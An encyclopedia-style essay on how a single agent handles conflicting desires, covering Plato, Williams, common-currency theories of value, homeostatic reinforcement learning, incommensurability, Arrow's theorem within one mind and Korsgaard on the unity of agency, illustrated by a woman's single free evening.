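# How a single agent coordinates and resolves conflicting goals and desires

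## What it is for one agent's goals to conflict

An agent is a being that can act, and almost every agent has more goals than it can reach. Its goals conflict when it cannot have everything it wants, or when it wants something and also wants the opposite. A thirsty animal that sees a predator at the waterhole has conflicting goals, and so does a person who has promised to be in two places at seven o'clock. Philosophers have written about such conflicts since Plato, often to find out what sort of unity a mind has. Biologists, neuroscientists, economists and computer scientists also study them, because an agent with one body has to do one thing rather than another.

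Theorists disagree about how a single agent manages conflicting goals. Some hold that it values all its options on one scale and chooses the highest. Others think that having only one body forces its drives into some order. Some philosophers say that the agent sides with one of its desires, while others point to plans and bargains that keep it acting consistently over time. Others doubt that an agent has to resolve all its conflicts to be one agent.

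A woman has one free evening, from six until midnight. She wants to finish an application, which is due at midnight and needs four more hours of work. She also wants to visit her brother in hospital, which would take three hours including the journey. And she wants to smoke, but wishes she did not want to.

### Drives, desires, goals, preferences and intentions

A drive is a state, such as hunger, that pushes behaviour toward meeting one need, whether or not the agent reflects on it. A desire is an attitude of wanting something to be the case, and a person can have one for years without acting on it. Philosophers usually take a desire to represent the thing desired, whereas a drive may be a simpler mechanism that represents nothing. The distinction is not always clear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, Kim Sterelny has argued that behaviour plausibly explained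 by desires can sometimes be explained equally well by drives. The woman's craving for nicotine may be little more than a drive, but her wish to see her brother is a desire, since she could not have it without some thought of him.

Philosophers disagree about what a desire is. *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna 2017) describes two classical views. On the motivational view, to desire to hear a symphony is simply to be inclined to hear it. On the evaluative view, it is to see hearing it as good in some way. The woman's craving fits the motivational view easily. A defender of the evaluative view has to add that she sees some good in the cigarette, perhaps only relief.

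A goal is any outcome toward which an agent's behaviour tends, whatever state directs it, such as a drive, desire or intention. A preference is a ranking of one option above another. Some writers define the ranking by the agent's choices, while others treat it as an inner state that explains those choices. The two rankings can differ. A woman who smokes every evening prefers smoking to abstaining in the first sense, though she might sincerely rank abstaining higher.

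An intention is a commitment to act, so it settles what to do in a way that desires don't. The American philosopher Donald Davidson at first held that having an intention is just having a suitable desire and belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of action now reject that reduction and follow Michael Bratman and others in giving intentions their own role in planning and guiding action. The evening shows why one might want the distinction. The woman is not at fault for wanting both to finish the application and to make the visit, but she would be muddled if she intended to do both tonight, knowing that they take seven hours and she has only six.

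### Contingent and essential conflict

Her conflict between the application and the visit is contingent, because she could satisfy both desires in other circumstances, such as a later deadline or a nearer hospital. In an essential conflict, no change of circumstances would help, because one desire is for p and the other is for not-p. Marino's *On essentially conflicting desires* addresses the debate over whether anyone really has such desires and how badly they would damage an agent.

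Bernard Williams argued in *Problems of the Self*, a collection that includes his 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency", that a very large range of conflicts are contingent even when they do not look it. He imagines a thirsty, lazy man who is comfortably seated, with his drinks elsewhere. The man wants a drink and wants to stay seated, and a bottle within arm's reach would satisfy both desires. He may tell himself that he wants to stay seated and wants to get up, which sounds like a contradiction, but he wants to get up only to reach a drink. Williams concludes that in most such cases "it is the world, not logic" that prevents the agent from satisfying both desires.

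Desire and aversion toward a single object are harder to treat like this, because nobody can both have a cigarette and not have it. Williams instead imagines the object without the features that repel. If cigarettes were harmless and did not smell, the woman might have no aversion left, and she would lose nothing by its absence, since a purely negative aversion is only a wish to avoid something. The conflict would then rest on the contingent fact that the attractive and repellent features come together. He admits that this treatment has limits. It is not obvious which fact would have to change for an Australian torn between a wintry Christmas in Austria and the familiar Christmas heat of home. And when the same features both attract and repel, which is how Williams understands ambivalence, the repellent features cannot be removed without removing the attractive ones.

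The woman's wish not to want to smoke is what the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a second-order desire, a desire about one of her own desires. It does not strictly contradict her craving, because a person could smoke without wanting to. But the wish is unsatisfied as long as the craving lasts, whether or not she smokes. A cigarette takes five minutes, so the difficulty is not a lack of time, as it is with the application and the visit.

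An agent in conflict need not want anything impossible. Tom, in another of Williams's examples, wants to marry Susan and wants to marry Joan, but he certainly does not want to marry both. Wanting each of two things does not add up to wanting the pair. Williams thought that obligations might behave in the same way, so that a person who ought to do A and ought to do B, and cannot do both, is not thereby under a contradictory obligation to do A-and-B. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, replied that this throws away too much. Someone who has promised to be at the gym at seven and at the airport at ten does conclude that she ought to do both. His remedy is to let obligations combine only where the agent can fulfil them together:

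If O(A) and O(B), then ◇(A ∧ B) implies O(A ∧ B).

Here O stands for "it ought to be that" and ◇ for "it is possible that". Beirlaen's rule concerns obligations. It would have exceptions if applied to wants, because Tom would not want both marriages even if the law allowed them. But a similar rule seems right for planning, since an agent that never combined its compatible goals could not make a single plan for an evening.

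Conflicts also differ in their timing. At six o'clock the woman is drawn to both the application and the visit. But suppose that at breakfast she ranked a day without smoking above a cigarette, and at nine in the evening she ranks the cigarette higher. She may have a clear preference at each moment, but the two rankings conflict, and a method that always picked her strongest current desire would not resolve the conflict.

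### Plato's argument for parts of the soul

The oldest extended argument about such cases is in Book IV of Plato's *Republic*. Plato has already found three classes in a well-ordered city, and he asks whether the soul contains three corresponding kinds of thing or whether we learn, get angry and feel hunger with the whole soul. He uses a principle about opposites to decide.

1. The same thing cannot do or undergo opposites in the same respect, in relation to the same thing, at the same time.
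2. To want something and to reject it are opposites, like drawing a thing toward oneself and pushing it away.
3. Thirst, simply as thirst, is for drink and for nothing else.
4. Some people are thirsty and yet refuse to drink.
5. So whatever holds them back must be different from whatever thirsts.

The qualifications in the first step rule out apparent counterexamples. A man who stands still while waving his hands is at rest in one part of himself and in motion in another. A top spinning in place is at rest with respect to its axis and in motion with respect to its circumference. An archer pushes the bow away with one hand and pulls it toward him with the other. The third step answers the objection that everyone desires only good drink. If that were so, a thirsty man who refused bad water would not be opposing his thirst, so Plato insists that plain thirst is a desire simply for drink, regardless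 of quality. He calls the part that calculates and forbids "rational" and the part that hungers and thirsts "appetitive".

Plato uses the story of Leontius to argue for a third part of the soul. Walking up to Athens from its port, the Piraeus, Leontius noticed corpses at the place of public execution. He wanted to look at them but was also disgusted. For a while he resisted and covered his head. Then the desire overpowered him, and he ran up to the bodies, called his own eyes wretches and told them, "take your fill of the fine spectacle". Plato concludes that anger can fight against appetite and so differs from it. He distinguishes anger, or spirit, from reason by observing that small children and animals have plenty of temper but little or no reason, and by citing Homer's description of Odysseus rebuking his own heart.

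Plato's argument gives no reason to divide the soul wherever desires compete. As Williams points out in a footnote, Plato allows the appetitive part to conflict with itself, which Plato's principle would rule out if the desires were opposed toward the same object in the same respect. The competing desires about the application and the visit therefore don't require dividing the soul. Neither does the change in the woman's ranking between breakfast and nine o'clock, because the principle applies only to opposites at the same time. Plato's argument needs a case like the craving and the refusal.

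Even there, the result is weaker than it looks. The top's "parts" are only its axis and circumference, and nobody would say that either has a life of its own. The second step is also doubtful. If desires are inclinations, as the motivational view holds, then one thing can have two opposed desires without contradiction, just as ropes can pull a crate in opposite directions. Plato could answer, as he does about the archer, that the pulls must come from different places. That is fair, but two different desires would meet that requirement. To show that the soul has parts, each with its own character and set of desires, he also needs to show that these states fall into groups, which does not follow from the principle of opposites.

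Plato presents the principle as a hypothesis and admits that whatever depends on it must fall if it proves false. Socrates also warns that understanding the matter properly would require a longer and harder inquiry. Plato's translator Paul Shorey remarks that we must treat the mind's faculties as distinct for some purposes and return to its unity for others. Shorey notes that Descartes accepted the struggle but kept the soul whole by assigning its supposed lower part to the body.

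### Why a desire can outlast a decision

Leontius still felt disgust as he ran. Williams compared desires with beliefs, focusing on how a desire can survive conflict in this way. In the cases he considers, two beliefs are consistent with each other but conflict because some further fact means they cannot both be true. For example, a man believes that a certain person became a minister in October 1964 and that this person is a Conservative. He then learns that no minister who took office that month was a Conservative. Seeing the conflict will tend to weaken at least one of his two beliefs. To believe something is to believe it true, so finding that two beliefs cannot both be true is already a step toward giving one up.

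Nothing similar follows for desires. When the woman realizes that she cannot both finish the application and see her brother, that alone does not weaken either wish. Philosophers often explain the difference by what Lauria and Deonna call direction of fit, a widely used but disputed metaphor. The idea is that a belief should change if it does not match the world, but it would be wrong to change a desire simply because it is frustrated.

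Conflicts of belief and conflicts of desire also differ after the person has decided. Someone who decides that a belief is false no longer holds it, except in odd cases where he says he can't help still believing it. A desire he has not acted on can return as a general wish for something of the same sort or as a wish for another particular thing of that sort, and it may return as regret if the chance has gone for good. Giving up a belief can bring regret too, as in Williams's examples of a scientist who has lost a pet theory and a father who must give up believing that his son survived a shipwreck. But their regret is explained only if they also wanted the belief to be true, whereas having a desire is enough to explain regret that it wasn't satisfied.

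So if the woman spends the evening at the hospital and misses the deadline, she may regret the application without thinking that she chose wrongly. Williams extends the point to moral conflict. Agamemnon, who killed his daughter so that his fleet could sail for Troy, may lie awake even if he has no doubt that he chose the better course. Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why someone *should* feel regret for not acting on a defeated reason. The objection has force against the moral claim but not against the psychological one, since a person can feel regret even if nobody could show that it is warranted.

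Williams does not claim that every unsatisfied desire leaves a trace. He thinks people have some control over their desires, and that a rational person will sometimes discourage one that keeps leading to frustration. He warns that this, taken far enough, becomes the ancient policy of wanting as little as possible, which may make a person's life coherent but leave them with hardly any life at all.

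### Buridan's ass

A different puzzle concerns an agent with equally strong reasons for each of two options. An ass stands midway between two equally good bales of hay and starves because it has no more reason to go to one than to the other. The puzzle is called Buridan's ass, after the fourteenth-century French philosopher Jean Buridan, but it is much older. In *On the Heavens*, Aristotle mentions a man who is extremely and equally hungry and thirsty, and equally far from food and drink, so he must stay where he is. Aristotle uses him as an analogy for the theory that the earth rests at the centre because nothing inclines it one way more than another, a theory he thinks leaves too much unexplained.

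Buridan's ass compares two bales of the same hay. Aristotle's man has to compare hunger with thirst, and calling them equal assumes that they can be measured on a common scale. Experimenters have since been able to examine that assumption in mice that are hungry and thirsty at once. Both the ass and the man complete the comparison and still do not act. An agent therefore needs a way to start moving even when neither option comes out ahead, such as flipping a coin.

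A coin toss would also get the woman out of her chair at six o'clock, with both of her wishes as strong as before, but it is less clear whether the choice would be hers. The same doubt applies to Leontius, whose desire drove him to the corpses while he cursed it. David Velleman argued in 1992 that people can disown the attitudes that cause their actions, so an action being caused by those attitudes is not the same as the agent taking part in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele replied that the agent does take part in these cases, but defectively. Their dispute is about authorship, and tracing every step by which the desire prevailed would not settle it. The woman's evening therefore raises three questions, and answering one need not answer the others. What process settles which of her goals she acts on? What makes settling this something she does, rather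 than something that happens in her? How much of the conflict can remain while she is still one agent?

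## The view that one scale of value settles conflicts

On the simplest account, an agent settles a conflict by giving each available option a value on a single scale and choosing the option with the highest value. Researchers call this scale a common currency because it allows hunger, thirst and safety to be compared, as money allows bread and train tickets to be compared. Goals that share a currency can still compete, but the scale always determines how much of one is worth giving up for some of another. On this view, an agent's goals need no further coherence.

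Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, found versions of this thesis in economics, psychology, neuroscience and behavioural ecology, which studies how behaviour serves survival and reproduction. Its defenders disagree about whether the currency is pleasure, biological fitness, reward or utility, the economists' term for how much an option is worth to an agent.

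### Rankings and money pumps

Decision theorists usually start from preferences and derive values from them. The logical properties of preferences are central to rational choice theory and, through it, to economics (*Preferences*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). Two of those properties, completeness and transitivity, together produce a ranking. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever the agent likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, it also likes A at least as much as C.

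An agent that meets both conditions can rank any finite list of options from best to worst, perhaps with ties. Each option can then be scored by counting the options on the list, including itself, that the agent likes no better than it. One option will score higher than another exactly when the agent prefers it.

These scores show only the order of the options, not how much better one is than another. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same ranking as 100, 2 and 1. To measure those differences, a theorist needs more evidence, such as which gambles the agent would accept. Someone who would give up the second option for a coin toss between the first and the third must see a bigger difference in value between the first and the second than between the second and the third.

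The best-known argument that preferences should be transitive is the money pump. Suppose a collector prefers print A to print B, B to C, and C to A. She owns C. A dealer offers her B in exchange for C and a pound, and she accepts because she prefers B. He then offers A for B and a pound, and she accepts again. Finally he offers C for A and a pound. She now has the print she started with and three pounds less, and the dealer can repeat the trades. Spurrett reports that most economists conclude from this argument that a viable agent cannot have cyclic preferences.

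The collector could avoid the loss by foreseeing the third offer and refusing the first. But she would then be relying on a further preference, for keeping her money, and her other three preferences would still form a cycle. So the argument shows that a cycle is dangerous to an agent that takes each offer as it comes, but it does not show that cycles are impossible. The argument also does not depend on a dishonest dealer, since an animal with cyclic preferences among three feeding sites would use energy each time it walked to the next.

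Transitive preferences also do not require a common currency. A man might rank evenings by how many minutes he spends with his family, and use the amount of work he does only to break ties. His preferences are complete and transitive, so no dealer can drain his money through a cycle of trades. Yet he would not give up a minute of family time for any amount of work. Philosophers call this a lexical ordering, because dictionaries sort words this way, by the first letter and then by the second. If both quantities can vary continuously, no assignment of a single real number to each evening can reproduce his ranking. Consistent choice therefore requires only an order, while the common currency thesis adds that every good has a rate of exchange with every other.

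### A scale that fits the choices and a scale that produces them

Spurrett distinguishes two claims that a biologist might be making by saying that an animal maximises something. The weaker claim is that the animal has what he calls an ultimate currency, meaning that its choices fit a scale, so an observer could describe them as if the animal were ranking its options by that quantity. The stronger claim is that it has a proximal currency, meaning that states inside the animal represent the values of its options and help to produce its choices.

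Clutch size in birds fits the modest claim but does not support the bolder one. Many species lay close to the number of eggs that would maximise the parents' lifetime offspring. Larger clutches leave chicks hungrier and leave fewer resources for later broods, but there is little reason to think that a bird weighs these effects. A conventional chess program does have a proximal currency, because it assigns a number to each position it examines and uses the numbers to choose a move.

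Researchers often infer from orderly choices that an agent has an inner scale of value. Shizgal and Conover studied rats that chose between a sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain. The rats treated a combination of the two as worth roughly the sum of its parts. Shizgal and Conover concluded that for choice to be orderly, the utility of all the competing resources "must be represented on a single, common dimension". Spurrett (2009), in *Need there be a common currency for decision-making?*, argued that the claim cannot be defended in this strong form. Orderly behaviour is some evidence for an inner scale, but how much depends on how badly other mechanisms would explain it. Some simple mechanisms, in which one behaviour shuts off another, explain a good deal of it.

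A scale based on what an agent wants can also rank its options differently from one based on its biological fitness. People choose to have sex with contraceptives, and laboratory animals will work for sweeteners that contain no nutrients. Both behaviors may be consistent with what the agent wants, but neither obviously serves its fitness.

### Spurrett's argument from efficiency

Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, argues that there was a good reason for an inner scale of value to evolve, even if one is not strictly necessary. He defines a preference as an inner state that represents the expected value of an action, given the current condition of the world and the animal. These states need not be conscious, and he is thinking more of rats and insects than of people.

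His argument begins with how hard it is for an animal to do the right thing at the right time. Actions use energy, water and time, expose the animal to predators, and keep it from doing something else. Their benefits are as different as food, rest, mates and nesting material. Both the drawbacks and the benefits vary with the surroundings and with what the animal currently lacks. Even the animal's information about its own body is poor. Temperature receptors, for example, are spread unevenly. On a human nose, receptors for cold outnumber those for warmth by about eight to one, while the lips have almost none for cold, so a person's overall sense of being too cold has to combine many unequal signals.

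Now suppose that the animal has states that assign a value to each action, and that these values change with its needs. Actions that lead to water gain value when it is short of water, and defensive actions gain value when it detects a predator. If the process that selects its actions uses these values, it will pick the better action more often, and the animal will get more of what it needs for the resources it uses.

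The values also have to be abstract. An animal may be short of calories on one occasion and of water or time on another, so calories can't always serve as the currency, though models of foraging often use them. Spurrett remarks that people who are not poor are more likely to run short of time than of money when they shop for groceries. The values have to measure everything the animal gives up by acting one way and not another, and only something as general as utility can do that.

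The philosopher Kim Sterelny defends a less demanding arrangement. He thinks that signals from inside the body are mostly reliable, since the parts of an animal have little reason to deceive one another, and that a fairly fixed hierarchy of drives is therefore enough for most creatures. Spurrett replies that a strictly fixed hierarchy is a lexical ordering, which makes an animal miss opportunities. An animal that put any gain in safety above any amount of food would refuse a feast to avoid a trivial risk. He adds that even if an animal switches between modes, such as foraging and defending its territory, it still has to choose among foods while it forages and decide when to switch.

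According to Spurrett, preferences help only with body parts that have more than one use, and only where simple cues are not enough to guide action. They would not help with a body part that, like a car's airbag, has one job and one trigger. Natural selection will favour preferences if their benefits outweigh the resources needed to build and run them, and if they can evolve from the existing design. Spurrett claims only that preferences *can* make action efficient, which leaves open whether a particular animal has them.

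He also thinks real animals fall well short of a complete and consistent scale. Nervous systems save capacity by coding quantities relative to a shifting baseline, so adding a poor option to a set can shrink the represented difference between two better ones. An animal may choose between foraging and resting before it compares any particular foods. Some urgent responses may bypass comparison altogether, and evaluation is probably spread through the brain, with duplicate values that can be inconsistent. This concedes a lot, because an agent with several partial scales could still trade food against risk in one situation and follow a fixed priority in another. The efficiency argument doesn't guarantee that those scales combine into a single ranking.

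### Pleasure as the scale

The argument from efficiency leaves open what the inner scale consists of. In *Pleasure the common currency*, the physiologist Cabanac (1992) proposed that it is pleasure. On his account, an agent adds up the pleasures and displeasures each option involves and chooses the option with the highest sum. The idea was old, and the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham had based his theory of conduct on it, but Cabanac thought it could be tested.

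Cabanac (1991) gives two kinds of evidence. The first is that how pleasant a sensation feels depends on what the body needs. Moderate warmth on the skin feels pleasant to people whose body temperature is too low and unpleasant to people whose body temperature is too high. The pleasure fades as body temperature returns to normal. Similarly, food tastes more pleasant to people when they are hungry than when they are full. So a person who pursued pleasant sensations would tend to do what her body required, even if she knew nothing about its condition.

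The second kind of evidence concerns conflict. In one experiment, people in swimsuits and tennis shoes walked on a treadmill in a chamber at temperatures from 25 down to 5 degrees Celsius and on slopes from level to 24 percent. They rated the pleasantness of the temperature and of the exercise separately, and the experimenters added the two ratings for each combination. In other sessions, the experimenters fixed either the slope or the temperature and let the walkers adjust the other. The walkers chose steep slopes in the cold and level walking in the warmth, and their choices fell where the summed ratings were highest.

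Another experiment tested how people weigh the pleasure of a video game against the discomfort of cold. Twelve people rated their enjoyment of the game every five minutes for an hour. In a second session, they rated their discomfort as the temperature in a chamber fell from 25 to 7 degrees. In a third, they played while the chamber cooled and could leave whenever they liked. If they were adding pleasures and displeasures, they should have left at about the point where the two earlier ratings cancelled out. The predicted and actual times correlated at about 0.98, though people typically stayed a few minutes longer than predicted. Cabanac attributed the delay to the time it took for the discomfort of the cold to clearly exceed the pleasure of the game.

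That fit is impressive, though it comes from only twelve people, and it is weaker evidence about the mechanism. The instructions told participants to use positive numbers for pleasure and negative numbers for displeasure, which gave them a common zero point they might not have used unprompted. Also, because the cold kept getting worse, a participant who left only because the discomfort reached a certain level might have left at nearly the same time.

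A more general difficulty is that people do not always want what they enjoy. Spurrett notes that most neuroscientists who study the question now treat wanting and liking as separate processes in the brain, and think that choices follow wanting. Mountaineers go to great lengths to reach places where they will be cold and in pain. The woman with the free evening might crave a cigarette that she knows she will hardly enjoy. A defender of Cabanac could reply that she is pursuing the pleasure of relieving the craving. That may be true of cigarettes, but if every motive counts as anticipated pleasure or relief, ratings of pleasure can no longer test the proposal.

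### Reward as a return to balance

In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) built a model that derives a common scale from bodily needs without mentioning feelings. The model combines theories of homeostasis with reinforcement learning. Theories of homeostasis describe how an organism keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar near their ideal values, or set points, but explain little about how it learns complicated behaviour to do this. Reinforcement learning describes how an agent learns from reward, but the modeller must decide what counts as a reward.

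The model treats the state of the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated quantity. Write hᵢ for the present level of quantity i and hᵢ* for its set point. The drive D is a measure of how far the body is from all its set points together:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here H is the whole bodily state, and m and n are constants that fix the shape of the measure. The reward from an outcome K, such as a meal, is the resulting fall in the drive:

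r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Food is rewarding to a hungry animal and punishing to an overfed one. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that D is ordinary Euclidean distance when m and n are both 2.

For example, an animal that is 6 units short of food and 2 units short of water is √(36 + 4), or 6.32, units from balance. Eating two units of food would reduce the distance to 4.47, a reward of 1.85. Drinking two units of water would remove its thirst but reduce the distance only to 6.00, a reward of 0.32. If the animal always takes the larger immediate reward, it will eat until the two deficits are equal.

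| Food deficit | Water deficit | Distance now | After two units of food | After two units of water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 6.32 | 4.47 | 6.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.47 | 2.83 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In the last row the options tie, and the animal is in the position of Aristotle's equally hungry and thirsty man.

The example also shows that one need can reduce the value of satisfying another. If the animal were not hungry, the same two units of water would take it from a distance of 2 to 0, a reward of 2.00. Severe hunger lowers that reward to 0.32, although the animal is just as thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin cite this as support for the model, since hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. When n is greater than m and both are greater than 1, the model also implies that larger portions are more rewarding, that food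 is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, and that the animal avoids risk.

An animal that only chased the next reward could do badly over a longer period, so the model's agent learns to maximise the sum of its future rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. Keramati and Gutkin proved that this is the same as minimising the discounted sum of its future distances from balance. For paths that end at the set point, a little algebra shows why. Most of the terms in the two sums overlap, which leaves

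total reward = D(H₀) − (1 − γ) × total distance

where H₀ is the starting state and both totals are discounted. If γ is less than 1, the only way to raise the reward is to lower the distance. If γ equals 1, the second term vanishes and every path to the set point earns the same reward. An animal could then starve itself almost to death and recover, and it would do as well as one that ate straight away. So an agent that pursues this kind of reward has to be impatient if it is to stay healthy.

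An animal cannot wait until it has digested a mouthful to learn how much it helped, so Keramati and Gutkin suggest that it estimates the reward from taste and smell. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach, although water by either route relieved thirst equally. The estimate can be wrong, which would explain the appeal of saccharin, so the scale that guides choice does not always reflect what the body lacks.

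The model assumes, rather than proves, that hunger and thirst have a common measure. Before squaring the two deficits and adding them, the modeller has to decide how much water counts as one unit alongside one unit of food. Suppose the modeller measures water in units a quarter of the size, so that the same thirst is now a deficit of 8. The distance is then √(36 + 64), or 10. Drinking the same amount as before lowers it to 6, while eating two units of food lowers it only to 8.94, so the animal should drink first. The choice of exponents also matters. If m and n are both 1, the deficits simply add, and food and water tie in the original example. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution may have set m, n and the set points. Evolution would also have to set the rates of exchange between needs, and experiments would have to test whether animals have stable rates of that kind.

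### Options that resist comparison

Many philosophers doubt that everything an agent values can go on one scale. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. For example, a student cannot say whether a place at music school is better or worse than a place at law school, and the law school then adds a £100 book grant. If the two places had been equally good, the grant should have made law school the better choice. But the student still cannot say which is better, so the original places were not equally good.

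Ruth Chang accepts the result of the test but draws a different conclusion. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) she argues that the options can still be compared and that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. Part of her case can be illustrated with a place at a dreadful music school, which is plainly worse than the place in law. If the music school improves by small steps, it seems odd that any one step should turn two options that can be compared into two that cannot. Critics have replied that arguments by small steps are unreliable, since the same method would show that no number of grains makes a heap.

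A defender of the single scale would say, more simply, that one place is better and the student cannot tell which. Similarly, a person who lifts two suitcases of nearly equal weight may be unable to say which is heavier, and adding an envelope to one will not help. This explanation seems right for some decisions. It is less convincing when the student knows everything relevant about both careers and still cannot say which is better, because then it is hard to say what fact she is missing.

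There is also a practical argument against leaving options unranked. Suppose the student holds the law place with the grant. She is willing to trade it for the music place, which she does not think worse, and then to trade that for a law place without the grant, which she does not think worse than music. She ends up with something she considers worse than what she had. She can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already given up. To do so, she must remember her earlier choices and be guided by them, but she does not need a complete ranking.

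Raz also thought that some refusals to compare are part of valuing a thing properly. A man who would not consider any sum of money for abandoning a friend may think that anyone who puts a price on a friendship is not much of a friend. He need not value the friendship at a very high price himself. Spurrett mentions related work on values that people treat as sacred and keep apart from ordinary trade-offs.

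These arguments mainly challenge the claim that the options have a common value. They are weaker against the claim that something in the agent compares them. The student will choose one school, and a process in her brain may well give it a slightly higher number when she fills in the form. But if that number reflects only which prospectus she read last, it explains her choice without showing that the choice was better or that the values were commensurable. So the objection does not refute a proximal currency, but it does weaken the idea that comparing values is enough to make her goals cohere.

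### Arrow's theorem inside one head

The remaining objection compares a single agent to a group. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that groups face a problem when they try to combine individual rankings into a collective one. In *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?* (1991), Gregory Kavka argued that a single person with several desires or standards can face the same kind of problem.

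An animal might have to choose between a meadow, a stream and its burrow. The meadow has the most food, the stream has some, and the burrow has the least. The stream has the most water, the burrow has damp walls, and the meadow is dry. The burrow is the safest, the meadow offers some cover, and predators gather at the stream.

| Need | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Meadow | Stream | Burrow |
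| Water | Stream | Burrow | Meadow |
| Safety | Burrow | Meadow | Stream |

Suppose the animal prefers whichever place is better for most of its needs. It then prefers the meadow to the stream because of food and safety, the stream to the burrow because of food and water, and the burrow to the meadow because of water and safety. The ranking for each need is consistent, but the animal's overall preferences form a cycle, which would leave it open to a money pump.

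People sometimes choose like this. In *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954), Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The three candidates differed in intelligence, looks and wealth in the same rotating pattern as in the table. Seventeen students gave cyclic answers, as they would if they had picked the candidate who was better in two of the three respects. The other 45 did not, so they must have chosen in some other way, perhaps by giving one quality more weight.

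Arrow's theorem shows that the trouble does not lie only with majority rule. Put in terms of needs, it concerns any rule that takes a ranking for each need and returns a complete and transitive ranking for the agent. Suppose that the rule must meet four conditions:

1. It works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. If one option is better than another for every need, it ranks higher overall.
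3. The overall order of two options depends only on how each need ranks those two.
4. No single need fixes the overall ranking regardless of the others.

With three or more options and at least two needs, no rule can satisfy all of these.

The fourth condition, which rules out dictators, has a practical justification in the case of drives, since an animal that always followed thirst, whatever else it lacked, would soon die. Arrow's own reason for the condition, that citizens deserve a say, does not apply to drives.

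The better reply is that the theorem lets the rule use only the order of the options for each need, while an animal may also have information about how much each option would help. Suppose the meadow scores 9 for food, 1 for water and 3 for safety, the stream scores 3, 4 and 1, and the burrow scores 1, 3 and 5. These scores preserve every ranking in the table, but their totals are 13 for the meadow, 8 for the stream and 9 for the burrow, so the cycle disappears. Adding scores violates the third condition, because the overall order of two places now depends on how much better one is than the other for each need, not just on which is better.

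This makes the objection partly an argument for a common currency. An agent that can compare the strengths of its needs can escape Arrow's result, while an agent with only rankings has to give up one of Arrow's conditions. But the reply helps only if a 4 for water means the same as a 4 for food, and neither the theorem nor the homeostatic model gives a reason to think it does. Where the strengths are not comparable, as Raz would say of friendship and money, the agent may have to accept an incomplete ranking or let one consideration take priority.

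### The evening on one scale

Suppose the woman values submitting the application at 10, seeing her brother at 8 and a cigarette at 1. She doesn't have time for both the application and the visit, and an unfinished application is worth nothing, so she has to value whole evenings rather than single hours. She does best to finish the application and smoke. If she values the visit at 12, perhaps because her brother's condition is worse than she thought, she should go to the hospital.

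Her wish not to want to smoke is harder to put on the scale. If she counts it as a penalty of 2 on the cigarette, she will abstain. But that treats the wish as one more weight beside the craving, and she may think it has a different status because it is her own view of the craving.

The higher total also doesn't make up for what she misses. If 10 and 8 measured amounts of the same thing, missing the visit should trouble her no more than taking ten pounds instead of eight. Williams argued, in discussing regret, that the loss can remain even when the decision was right. A defender of the single scale can answer that it measures only how much each option matters for choice, and that two things can matter to a comparable degree without being interchangeable. That seems correct, but it means that the scale leaves out some of what she cares about in the two options.

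By nine o'clock the cigarette's value may have risen from 1 to 4, enough to outweigh the penalty. According to the scale, she should then smoke, and nothing in it gives the ranking she made at breakfast authority over her present one.

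## The view that sharing one body forces unity

Another view is that having only one body may be enough to make the woman one agent. She has to act on all her desires with the same hands and legs, and she cannot go to the hospital while she sits at her desk. Her body can therefore do nothing useful until something settles which desire will control it. One version of this argument comes from a debate about personal identity, and another from biologists' study of reflexes.

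### Korsgaard's reply to Parfit

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a person's existence consists only in the existence of a brain and body and a series of connected physical and mental events. He denied that any further fact, such as having the same soul, makes someone the same person next year. He thought this should affect how much people care about their own futures. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard accepted, for the sake of argument, his account of what exists. She replied that people still have practical reasons to regard themselves as a single agent.

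Korsgaard first considers a person at a single moment. Someone reading a book may also be tapping her foot and feeling thirsty, and she has ambitions and vices that she isn't thinking about. It is not obvious what makes all of these belong to one person. Korsgaard takes a clue from Aristotle, who held that whatever starts movement must be one thing. People have conflicting desires, but they still do one thing rather than another.

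She then asks the reader to imagine that the two halves of his brain disagree about what to do and send contradictory orders to his limbs. The two halves of his body try to do different things, and neither half of the brain achieves anything, so they have to reach a decision somehow. Similarly, a person must act and has only one body to act with, so she has to eliminate the conflicts among her motives, whether or not she has a soul.

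An agent can hardly avoid acting, since even sitting still is a use of the body. It is less clear that her motives must agree before she can act. Two motives interfere with each other only if they need the same part of the body in incompatible ways, and a person can walk to work while arguing on the phone. Even when motives do conflict, the body will move as soon as one overpowers the other. In Plato's Republic, Leontius's desire to look at corpses overpowers his disgust, and he runs to them while cursing his own eyes.

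Korsgaard rests her case on the standpoint of someone deciding what to do, as well as on the body. She allows that the strongest desire may always win. But a person who is deliberating can't think of her decision that way, because waiting to see which desire wins is not making up her mind. She has to think as if there were something over and above her desires, namely herself, that chooses among them.

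Choosing in this sense requires reasons for or against acting on a desire. The strength of a desire can be one of those reasons. A man might decide to eat before he works because he is too hungry to concentrate. This differs from hunger simply driving him to the kitchen. According to Korsgaard, someone who chooses for reasons must have some principle or way of choosing that she regards as expressing herself, and identifying with that principle unifies her.

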